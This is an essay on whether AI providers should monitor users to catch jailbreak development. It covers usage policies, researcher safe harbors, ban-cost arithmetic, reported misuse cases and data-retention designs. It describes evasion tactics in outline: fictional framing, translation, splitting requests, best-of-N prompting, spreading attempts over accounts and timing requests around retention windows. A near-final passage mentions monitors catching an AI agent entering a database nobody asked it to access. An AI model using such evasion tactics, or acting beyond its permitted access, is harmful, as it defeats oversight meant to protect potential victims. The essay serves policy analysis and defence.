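# Should AI Providers Monitor Their Users to Detect Attacks Being Developed?

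## The question and the people it affects

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French firm Mistral AI run large AI models as online services. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the provider's computers send back an answer, so the provider can see and record both. Providers also build in safeguards, usually by training the model to refuse certain requests and by adding filters that stop dangerous prompts or answers. Some users try to get past these safeguards, and providers monitor their services partly to find them. People disagree about how far this monitoring should go, because those who test a model's defenses in the public interest behave much like those who want to break them for gain.

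Two users of an AI service might both ask its model for ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One is a criminal who wants to use it against a small hospital. When the model refuses, he presents the request as a scene from a novel, then translates it into a language few people speak, then splits it into innocent-looking parts, and he keeps notes on which changes helped. The other is a doctoral student who studies how well the model's safeguards hold up. She asks for ransomware because she needs a request that the model ought to refuse. She tries the same methods and also keeps notes, but she plans to count how many of her attempts succeeded, tell the provider and publish the figures.

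The provider cannot tell the student from the criminal by their prompts, because the prompts do not reveal what either user intends or will do with the answer outside the service. The student could say that she is a researcher, but the criminal could say the same. She also cannot avoid suspicion by making milder requests, because she would then be testing only how the safeguards handle mild requests. To tell the two apart, the provider has to look at who holds each account and what else that person has done.

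### Jailbreaks, research and attack development

Both users are looking for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks are limited and yield only ransomware, for example, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests, including questions about poisons or explosives, and is therefore more useful to an attacker. To catch such attempts, providers use classifiers, automated systems that label a prompt or an answer as allowed or suspect. When a classifier or another monitor finds an interaction or an account suspect, the record of that suspicion is called a flag, and it does not prove anything about the user's purpose.

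The student is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In computer security, a red team traditionally had the permission of the organization it attacked. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI researchers use the term more loosely, applying it also to outsiders who test a released model with or without the developer's consent.

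To decide whether such testing counts as good-faith research, Longpre and colleagues start from a definition that the US Department of Justice published in 2022. It appears in the policy under which, as CyberScoop reported, the department stopped seeking criminal charges against good-faith security researchers. Under this definition, the tester's sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a flaw, she must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and she must use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety. The department wrote the definition for computer security, and Longpre and colleagues extend it to research that draws out any behavior a company's usage policy normally disallows. A provider would find the definition hard to apply because it depends mostly on the tester's purpose and on how she later uses what she learns, and a log of prompts contains neither. HackerOne,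 which runs programs through which outside testers report flaws to firms, uses almost the same wording and adds in its *Safe Harbor* guidance that the firm under test should not decide alone whether a tester has met the standard.

Attack development is the trial and refinement of a jailbreak, or of some other attack on a model, before anyone uses it to cause harm. In ordinary misuse, by contrast, a person asks for harmful help and accepts whatever answer comes. The criminal's first request for ransomware was ordinary misuse, and the refusal might have ended the matter. He moved on to attack development when he spent his evenings hunting for a wording that worked. By the time he sent the ransomware to the hospital, the provider had lost most of its chance to prevent the attack. Prompts written during development may look less alarming than the eventual crime, since an attacker can first try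 out a technique on a mildly forbidden question. The student does the same work as the criminal during development but does not go on to attack anyone.

### What a provider can do

The least intrusive response is to block one request. A classifier checks the text and stops it, and the provider does not need to know anything about the person who wrote it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* accepts that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The student loses little, since a blocked prompt is one more result for her table, but she may have trouble interpreting it. Longpre and colleagues point out that an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter caught the prompt, the model declined, or the user interface cut the answer off.

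Account-level monitoring goes further and judges an account by the pattern of its activity over time. Forty rewordings of one refused request in an evening suggest, more strongly than a single refused request, that the user is trying to get around the refusal. Google's *Abuse monitoring* guidelines for the Gemini API, which software developers use to call its models, describe automated scans of all usage and manual review when a project "consistently exhibits" suspicious activity. Google warns on a help page that after repeated violations it may restrict a person's use of its generative AI products, their Google account, or both.

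A criminal who expects a provider to judge him by his account history can spread his attempts over a dozen accounts. Cross-account monitoring means searching for accounts that act together. Anthropic forbids users from coordinating malicious activity across accounts or opening several to avoid detection, and Mistral AI, in its *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026), forbids any individual from holding more than one. A company probably could not enforce either rule without comparing accounts. That comparison might also flag a university laboratory whose five members run the same test prompts from five accounts.

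The dispute is mainly about account-level and cross-account monitoring. Both require the provider to keep some record of what people did and link it to a person or group, and both can lead the provider to act against the person. According to OpenAI's help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the response, and bans accounts for egregious behavior only "in a very limited set of circumstances". But a ban ends the student's study and everything else she was doing on the account.

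### What the usage policies forbid

A usage policy sets out what a provider's customers may and may not do with its service. Customers who break it also break their contract, and the provider may then limit how many queries they can make or ban them, as Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI all forbid attempts to get around safeguards, including attempts without a harmful purpose, though they make different exceptions.

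OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the version in force since November 20, bans "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". The second phrase describes the student's project almost exactly. The policy also allows customers to use OpenAI's models for research, evaluation and benchmarking, but that permission applies only within the rules on training competing models, so it does not lift either ban. OpenAI may grant specific partners an exception after weighing who they are, what they propose, what precautions they will take and what they commit to. The exception then covers only that partner, that use and those conditions. Separately, OpenAI runs a bug bounty program, which rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws and has its own rules for participation.

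Anthropic's usage policy bans users from intentionally bypassing its guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic" by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. Its two examples are jailbreaking and prompt injection, which usually means slipping instructions into material that a model will read. The policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Anthropic exempts security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, and research within an authorized bug bounty program, but this exemption is attached to its rules on breaking into computer systems and networks. The jailbreaking rule is in another part of the policy, and its only stated exception is prior authorization. Anthropic also has verification programs for cybersecurity and the life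 sciences that let people apply for adjusted safeguards.

Google keeps more discretion for itself. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from generating content that helps to circumvent safety filters, but the company "may make exceptions" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A researcher could reasonably hope to qualify but could not be sure beforehand, because Google decides. Google's general terms of service are stricter. They ban jailbreaking and adversarial prompting "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs", according to the July 2026 text preserved in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Conduct and Abuse Policy* record. A student working outside those programs would therefore be breaking the terms of service while relying on Google's discretion under the policy.

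Mistral AI's clause is the strictest as written. Its European consumer terms, in force since April 2026, prohibit bypassing "security or moderation mechanisms" and "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing", with no exception for research. ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions* record from May 2026 shows the same ban in the company's terms for business customers. The ban therefore also affects people outside AI safety research, such as a firm that routinely tests its suppliers' security and would need Mistral AI's authorization to test Mistral AI.

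The rule seems to have grown stricter recently. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), since replaced, had no sentence about safety filters. By the following April, the company had added an instruction not to "circumvent security protections and AI safety filters", reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and AI Safety Filter Circumvention* record. The 2025 policy also did not apply to Mistral AI's open-source models or to products running on a customer's own infrastructure. The student could therefore have experimented freely on a model she had downloaded, but she would have learned little about the filters around the hosted service. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers prefer to test deployed systems with millions of users because those pose the immediate risks.

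Under the current rules, the student is in breach at OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI unless she has permission, and at Google unless she is in one of its testing programs. The strictness is understandable, because if a provider exempted everyone with a good purpose, criminals would claim to have one. But it leaves a researcher without permission dependent on how the provider chooses to enforce its rules.

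### The main positions

The providers treat monitoring as an ordinary part of running a safe service. OpenAI writes that it monitors and enforces its policies "with privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes", and lets users appeal. Anthropic's Safeguards Team handles detection and monitoring, and may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation. Google uses automated systems and human review to look for violations, including attempts to circumvent safety protections, and also hears appeals. On the providers' view, the student should ask first. The companies can see much of what attackers do on their services, but they also have an interest in who gets to publish their products' weaknesses. Both facts affect how much weight their account deserves.

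Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 authors mostly at universities, ask AI companies to promise a safe harbor, meaning that they will neither sue good-faith researchers nor suspend their accounts. They accept that providers must act against misuse, and they do not want the promise to weaken the processes that prevent it. They do not think it is enough for researchers to ask permission first, because in their experience admission to company access programs can depend on personal connections, and a company that picks its own examiners can favor those who share its outlook. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) are sharper in their policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, which accuses AI companies of "implicitly threatening to ban" independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. HackerOne (2026) has since turned the idea into a standard commitment for firms to adopt. HackerOne sells testing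 programs and names Anthropic among its customers, so it has a commercial reason to want more testing, but it also has some knowledge of what companies will sign.

People can also object to the monitoring itself, whoever it catches, and want it kept narrow. One reason is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and a search for a few attackers may have to cover everyone's conversations. The other reason is power, since a company that watches all use of its model can also decide who may examine it. Longpre and colleagues point out that leading models require an account, unlike search engines, and that the public can't see their answers, as it can with many social media posts. Developers therefore have more control over access than earlier platforms had. Even with less control, social media companies used their terms of service to keep researchers out and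 limit bad publicity.

Neither Longpre and colleagues nor HackerOne concludes from this that providers should monitor less. Someone who did draw that conclusion would let a provider block dangerous requests as they arrive, but would require strong grounds before it examined an account's history or linked that account to others. That rule would probably let the student keep her account, but it might also let the criminal keep his for longer.

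## Why developing an attack can expose the attacker

The case for examining account histories starts from the fact that safeguards can fail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that probably no provider can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would likely find a universal jailbreak in the future. The government had apparently ordered the suspension because it had learned of a possible jailbreak, so Anthropic had reason to argue that one jailbreak need not be a disaster. It argued that it had made universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and monitored the service thoroughly enough to detect successful attacks quickly and shut them down.

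Monitoring adds to the difficulty of developing an attack by making each failed attempt risky. On an unmonitored service, a refusal delays the criminal by only a few seconds, and he can try a thousand wordings almost as easily as ten. But if the provider counts suspicious attempts against his account, each failure brings him closer to losing it. He cannot simply avoid failing, because he learns from his failures which wordings the safeguards catch.

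### How many failures an attack takes

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives some idea of how long developing an attack can take. Anthropic challenged the public to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four worked for at least 33 hours, and that they averaged 50. Even after getting seven answers, each of them needed at least three hours to get the eighth.

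Participants could submit an answer and learn how well it scored. A real attacker gets no such feedback, so he might need longer. But Anthropic ran the challenge on earlier classifiers than the ones it released, and it warned that the released ones might be easier to beat, partly because it had designed them to block fewer innocent requests. Attackers who automate their work also run into these failures. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) found that an automated search for jailbreaks set off many flags, which suggests that providers should monitor across interactions as well as one at a time.

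Even a mediocre monitor can be useful when an attacker has to get past it many times. Suppose a criminal's plan requires 100 forbidden requests, and the monitor has only a 3 percent chance of recognizing each one. If detections are independent, his chance of getting all 100 past the monitor is about one in twenty. Because the provider only has to catch him once, it could tolerate a model that skilled people can jailbreak, provided it bans the people it catches and makes it hard for them to return.

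The chances are probably not independent, however, because an attacker who finds a wording that the monitor misses will use it for his other requests too. The calculation is also not very reassuring when a plan needs only a few answers. Anthropic expects that a novice trying to build a chemical or biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a little guidance would be enough. In ordinary cybercrime, by contrast, the damage grows with the amount of work that criminals get from a model, so a provider that stops half of that work prevents some harm even if every gang keeps operating.

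### A model of how safeguards deter misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a calculation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. This one considers a hypothetical AI developer and a novice attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The calculation estimates how much safeguards reduce this misuse by making it take longer.

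The developer first assembles a set of harmful requests that represents what such an attacker would ask. Red teamers then try to get useful answers to them, in any order and with any resources a novice might have, including jailbreaks posted online. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each red teamer's results form a curve that relates the time she spent evading safeguards to the number of requests she got the model to fulfill.

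The effect of bans has to be tested separately, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and their results would become erratic. In the main test, the developer bans nobody, but tells a red teamer when she would have lost her account and adds time to her score. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get around the developer's identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure to account for illegal methods that a criminal could use but the red team could not.

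To turn these times into an estimate of risk, the developer needs several more inputs. Experts estimate *a*, the number of attempts in a year, and *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt. They also estimate *f(t)*, the distribution of the time *t* that attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)*, the chance that an attacker who spends that much time succeeds. The annual risk is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

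The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, from those who give up early to those who persist for months. The developer needs a version of *p(t)* for a world without the AI assistant, another for the assistant without safeguards, and a third for the assistant with them. Experts estimate the first from their knowledge of the threat and the second with the help of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. The red team's results convert the second into the third. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, and evading safeguards for *r* requests takes *E(r)* days in total, then:

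p<sub>with safeguards</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>without safeguards</sub>(r/Q)

The equation means that an attacker can reach the same chance of success as before, but only after spending extra days on evasion. Suppose he needs 60 answers and can use three a day, the maximum that Clymer and colleagues assume for a novice in their example. Without safeguards, he finishes in 20 days. To use invented figures, suppose evasion adds 40 days, and half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60. The safeguards would then cut the number who get all 60 answers by four fifths, even though every answer is still available. The developer calculates the risk that the assistant adds by subtracting the risk without it from the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place.

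Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if someone releases a universal jailbreak and the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable threshold, because novices still had to carry out long projects. They assume the developer responds within one month by repairing the safeguards or restricting access, though they call the one-month figure arbitrary. They leave open what to do about attacks that take only a few days.

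The numbers in the example are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, but think a developer could compensate by choosing cautious values. The model probably understates the value of bans in some ways and overstates it in others. It counts a ban only as lost time, which leaves out any benefit from arresting the attacker or learning what he was planning. But it also assumes that the developer checks its customers' identities, which makes a new account hard to get. A ban would delay an attacker much less if anyone could open an account with an email address.

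### What a ban costs the attacker

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on replacing a lost account. Suppose an attack needs *F* flagged attempts before it works, the provider bans an account after *b* flags, and a new account costs *c*. The attacker then uses up about *F/b* accounts and pays:

cost = (F/b) × c

The following table uses only invented numbers and assumes that an attack takes 600 flagged attempts. An account might cost $2 if the attacker needs only a throwaway email address, $10 if he also needs a phone number, and $200 if he has to pay somebody to pass an identity check for him.

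| Provider bans after | Accounts used | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $10 each | Cost at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flags | 30 | $60 | $300 | $6,000 |
| 5 flags | 120 | $240 | $1,200 | $24,000 |
| 1 flag | 600 | $1,200 | $6,000 | $120,000 |

Halving *b* or doubling *c* doubles the attacker's cost. The provider has less room to change *b*, because it cannot go below one flag. Classifiers make mistakes, so banning people after a single flag would also lose the provider many innocent customers. It can raise *c* much further by checking identities, though honest customers then have to go through the checks as well. Only the most expensive combination in the table would exhaust the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice, but the time needed to set up accounts might stop him sooner. If each of 120 new accounts took half a working day, he would spend 60 working days setting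 them up.

The formula also shows that an attack becomes cheaper when the provider responds slowly. Suppose the provider bans accounts after five flags but takes two days to review each one, while the attacker makes 100 flagged attempts a day. He collects 205 flags before he loses an account, so the whole attack takes three accounts instead of 120 and costs him $30 at $10 per account. An attacker whose whole attack draws fewer flags than the threshold pays nothing extra, because he finishes before the provider bans him.

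Cross-account monitoring, by contrast, makes developing an attack more expensive. Suppose the attacker spreads his attempts over ten accounts at a time, and the provider links them, counts their flags together and bans all ten after five flags. He now loses ten accounts instead of one, so at $10 an account his bill rises from $1,200 to $12,000. That is a strong reason to compare accounts, despite the risk to research groups.

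Reports of real attackers suggest that well-organized groups replace accounts easily. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba reached Anthropic's Claude models through a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. A French-speaking hacktivist instead ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. For him, *c* was the effort of finding another key. He also mixed his traffic with that of each key's rightful owner, so banning the account would have cut off the victim too.

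A ban can still inconvenience such a group, and may stop a lone amateur altogether. OpenAI also faces returning users. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a case of "recidivism" by an influence operation of likely Russian origin. Neither company's description of its returning attackers includes the price of a replacement account, which a provider would need to use the formula.

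### At what stage providers caught attackers

Providers' published cases include some attackers who were caught during development, before they harmed anyone, but in many others the provider acted after the harm had begun. Anthropic found that the French-speaking hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media organizations. A Russian espionage group had targeted more than 20 organizations and stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data. OpenAI banned the accounts of scammers who were advertising jobs in Cambodia and may already have dealt with hundreds of targets.

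Providers seem to do better against covert influence campaigns, which take time to find an audience. Anthropic says it can often see such an operation while its members are still choosing targets and writing material. It banned a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which drew little response from real readers. The Russian campaign in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also appears to have reached relatively small audiences. Both campaigns were already public when the companies acted, and it is hard to know how many readers they would have gained if the companies had waited.

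AI providers have banned some users who were still planning or building a harmful tool. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts, apparently belonging to Russian-speaking criminals, that used ChatGPT to develop and refine malware. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a banned user who was drafting a proposal for a system to track the travel of people classed as Uyghur-related. OpenAI could not establish whether anyone had built or used the system. Anthropic banned an Iranian spyware developer who had used Claude to engineer and test his tools, though not to run live operations. It also banned a group in Yemen that was designing guided weapons, but only after the group had test-fired a rocket and come back to ask why the test had apparently failed.

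Such cases may be common. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), that 67.3 percent of those accounts had used AI to write malware. It is unclear from this percentage how many had already used the malware on a victim.

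Most of these people were using the model to develop malware, weapons or propaganda. Less is documented about attack development, which targets the model's own safeguards. The clearest example is an unnamed AI laboratory that wanted Claude's reasoning, the working the model produces on the way to an answer, which Anthropic tries to protect. The laboratory wanted it for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. According to Anthropic, the laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, and the laboratory then used the techniques that had worked in a larger attack.

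This is almost exactly the trail of failures we would expect if the argument for monitoring is right. Anthropic could reconstruct it afterwards, but the laboratory still got as far as the larger attack. The campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* also went on for some time before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI traced its earliest activity to the first week of July 2026 and announced on September 30 that it had recently disrupted the campaign.

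None of these cases shows a provider stopping someone who was still searching for a working jailbreak. Providers may ban such people every day without reporting it. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which are unlikely to include a person who loses his account after fifty failed prompts. Providers could settle the question by publishing how many accounts they ban for attempted jailbreaking, how many flags each account had collected, and how many of the users had already succeeded. Until they do, the claim that monitoring catches attackers during development rests mainly on reasoning and laboratory tests.

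There is somewhat better evidence that strong safeguards make attackers give up on a particular model. Anthropic watched the Chinese company Zhipu try to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and eventually give up because the safeguards had spoiled its results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic attributes Zhipu's decision to give up on Fable to the model's cyber safeguards in general, so the case supports making attacks harder but doesn't show how much bans contributed.

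### Attackers who move to open-weight models

Zhipu's next step illustrates the main objection, which is that an attacker who finds one service too well guarded can go elsewhere. He can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it on hardware he controls, where no provider can see him. The company that monitors most carefully may then lose sight of him.

How much this matters depends on how good the open-weight models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The second estimate is more relevant to the criminal who wants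 ransomware. He can probably get help from a downloaded model roughly as good as the best hosted model was half a year ago.

Monitoring hosted models therefore cannot keep a dangerous ability away from an attacker permanently, but it can delay him by some months each time a provider releases a stronger model. The delay is useful if other people act during it, for example if software companies use the new model to find and repair flaws before criminals can exploit them with an equally capable one. Monitoring is much less useful for an ability that open-weight models already have. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, the risk in a world without the hosted assistant rises as open-weight models improve, so the assistant's safeguards have less added risk to prevent.

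Not all attackers have left the hosted services, however. According to Anthropic, a financially motivated Russian-speaking hacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. The hacker and the users of stolen keys presumably had other models available but still preferred Claude. Alibaba, which makes its own models, ran thousands of fraudulent accounts, but this is weak evidence about ordinary criminals because a company that wants to copy Claude has to use it.

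Many attackers use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different points in their work. Anthropic reports that a China-based researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defenses used Claude alongside a model on his own network. In another case, a platform serving virologists, some of them at military institutions, sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform, but the operator returned within days. A provider monitoring such a user sees only the work he sends it, which may look harmless. Anthropic shared its findings with other affected AI companies. This helps if another company hosts the attacker's second model, but not if he runs it himself.

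The attacker can also practice on a downloaded open-weight model, where failed attempts cannot get him banned, and move to the hosted service once his jailbreak works. This reduces *F*, the number of flagged attempts in the cost formula. If practice cut *F* from 600 to 60, a provider that banned accounts after 20 flags would ban three of his accounts instead of 30. Practice would probably not eliminate the flags, because the downloaded model does not include the provider's classifiers, and he can learn how they respond only by testing them on the live service. But if he needed only 15 flagged attempts, he would succeed before the same provider banned him.

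## What providers record, how long they keep it and who reads it

A provider that bans accounts after 20 flags has to keep a record of earlier flags. The record can be a count or full transcripts, and the provider can keep it for a day or for years. These choices affect which attackers the provider can catch and how much it learns about its other users.

### One prompt, from sending to deletion

Suppose the doctoral student uses the API to send one of her ransomware requests to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's publicly available model. Classifiers check the request as it arrives, and Anthropic does not need to store anything for this check. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that when the first Fable model launched, Anthropic could pass requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user about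 the switch.

Anthropic stores prompts and answers from its Covered Models for 30 days so that automated systems can compare them with other requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that employees cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. The document gives a flag from an automated system as an example of a reason to open a conversation, so there may be others. Anthropic's setup guide, *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, reserves access for "safety and security purposes" generally.

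Anthropic deletes a conversation after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the text or its systems have flagged the conversation. It may keep a flagged session for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Most of the student's requests are likely to be flagged, so Anthropic could hold her transcripts about 24 times as long as an ordinary customer's. The transcripts might include unpublished methods and working jailbreaks against the company's own product.

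### Current terms

The terms depend at least as much on the type of customer as on the provider. Businesses, but generally not individuals, can apply for zero data retention, an agreement that the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them.

| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts and answers | Who may read them | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years if the user allows training | Authorized staff, to enforce the usage policy or with the user's consent | 2025 |
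| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then usually up to 30 days | Trained staff, alongside automated systems | 2025 |
| Gemini app | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed | Human reviewers, for some chats | 2025 |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos models | 30 days; up to 2 years after a flag | Approved reviewers | November 2026 |
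| Claude API, zero data retention | No storage after the answer; up to 2 years after a flag | Staff, for flagged material | November 2026 |
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it | OpenAI, to enforce its policies | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No storage, except images that may show child sexual abuse | Staff, for those images | Autumn 2026 |
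| Gemini API | 55 days | Authorized staff, for suspicious projects | 2025 |
| Google Cloud, enterprise | No storage if Google exempts the customer from abuse logging and the customer turns off caching | Nobody, under that exemption | 2025 |

Anthropic's documents are not entirely consistent about retention for its other API models. One page lists 30 days as standard, but Anthropic writes elsewhere that by default it retains conversation content only for its most capable models.

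Zero-retention agreements also have exceptions. Anthropic's batch service, which a researcher might use to submit thousands of test prompts, stores data for 29 days even if her organization has such an agreement. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for particular models, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep material that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

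### What a provider misses if it stores nothing

Under zero data retention, a classifier checks each request and the provider then discards the text. The classifier still receives earlier turns of the same conversation, because the customer's software normally resends them with each new message, but it has no access to the customer's previous conversations.

Attackers can exploit this gap with best-of-N jailbreaking, sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. They can also split a forbidden project into harmless-looking tasks and give each its own conversation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts and threats disguised as routine research among the risks that may become visible only across interactions. A thief using a stolen API key may be equally hard to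 spot, since each request can look like the key owner's ordinary work.

How long a provider stores requests matters too. Suppose a monitor always recognizes a plan from five related requests seen together, but never from four. An attacker who needs 60 answers can send four requests, wait until the provider has deleted them, and send four more. With 30 days of storage, this would take about 14 months. With seven days it would take about 14 weeks, and with no storage he could finish in an afternoon. He could go faster by using several accounts, unless the provider compared them.

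This supports keeping data for some time, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues only for a "meaningful period" and never shows that detection requires 30 days. Anthropic could make a better case for 30 days by publishing how many attacks it had found after one week, two weeks and four weeks.

### The 30-day rule and its critics

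Anthropic made storage mandatory on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. In an April note on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety commitments first published in Anthropic (2023), the company had reported finishing an internal study of how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. The June rule applies to what Anthropic calls Covered Models, whose abilities create elevated risks if misused. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

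Anthropic's main reason for retention was that it could not detect some attacks by looking at one request at a time. In its statement on the US directive that forced it to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily, it also said that retention "allows us to research and mitigate jailbreaks". A provider can study how a successful attack worked and repair the safeguard if it has kept the text, but otherwise it may know only that something went wrong.

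In a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, objected that the rule overrode agreements customers had already negotiated and gave them no way to opt out. Customers could keep zero retention only by staying with older models.

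Banks, hospitals and law firms had particular difficulty. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify its own clients, rewrite contracts and comply with rules about who can see the data. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models.

Forrester also noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order on sharing AI models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility had moved closer together. The match is weak evidence for this because, by Forrester's own description, the order set up a voluntary framework for sharing models before release, which is different from sharing customers' conversations.

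Competition added to the pressure. On August 19 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns without giving its staff access to the text. Less than two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system. Willing's headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention remains the default for Covered Models.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that moves the stored conversations to the customer's side. The company worked out this design with more than 100 organizations, including large US banks.

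The customer sets up storage in its own account with a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, and its prompts and Claude's answers go there. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The customer decides who else may open the files.

A customer can also encrypt the text with a key that the customer controls. Anthropic's software still has to use the key to analyze the text. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that, for such keys in general, the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with them. The customer can therefore check how often Anthropic's systems used the key, but not the results of the analysis.

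Automated systems then analyze a rolling window of traffic, adding new conversations as old ones drop out. The systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. They can also detect an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breaking into a database that nobody asked it to access. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud company runs this analysis and the data stays within its environment.

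If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert for the customer's security team. Anthropic calls the alert a "Safety Case", although it has little in common with the structured safety argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. The alert contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own storage. According to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the team then reports back to Anthropic.

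Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, 2026, but still had to add support for Microsoft's Foundry platform. During the transition, it is letting some organizations use the Fable models for internal work with ordinary zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* notes that the company may withdraw this permission, including in response to misuse, and that its real-time classifiers still apply. For now, though, some customers can use a model without the storage that Anthropic considers necessary for it. Anthropic may reasonably regard a large bank as a low risk, but the exception makes storage look less strictly necessary than the June rule implied.

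### What the new design leaves unsolved

The design works best when the customer is the victim. If a hacker is using a bank's stolen API key, the bank has every reason to act on an alert. The design works less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because a company building spyware would receive the alerts about its own project, and its employees would decide what to tell Anthropic. Eligibility checks should exclude many such companies, but not a dishonest employee on the security team of a respectable one.

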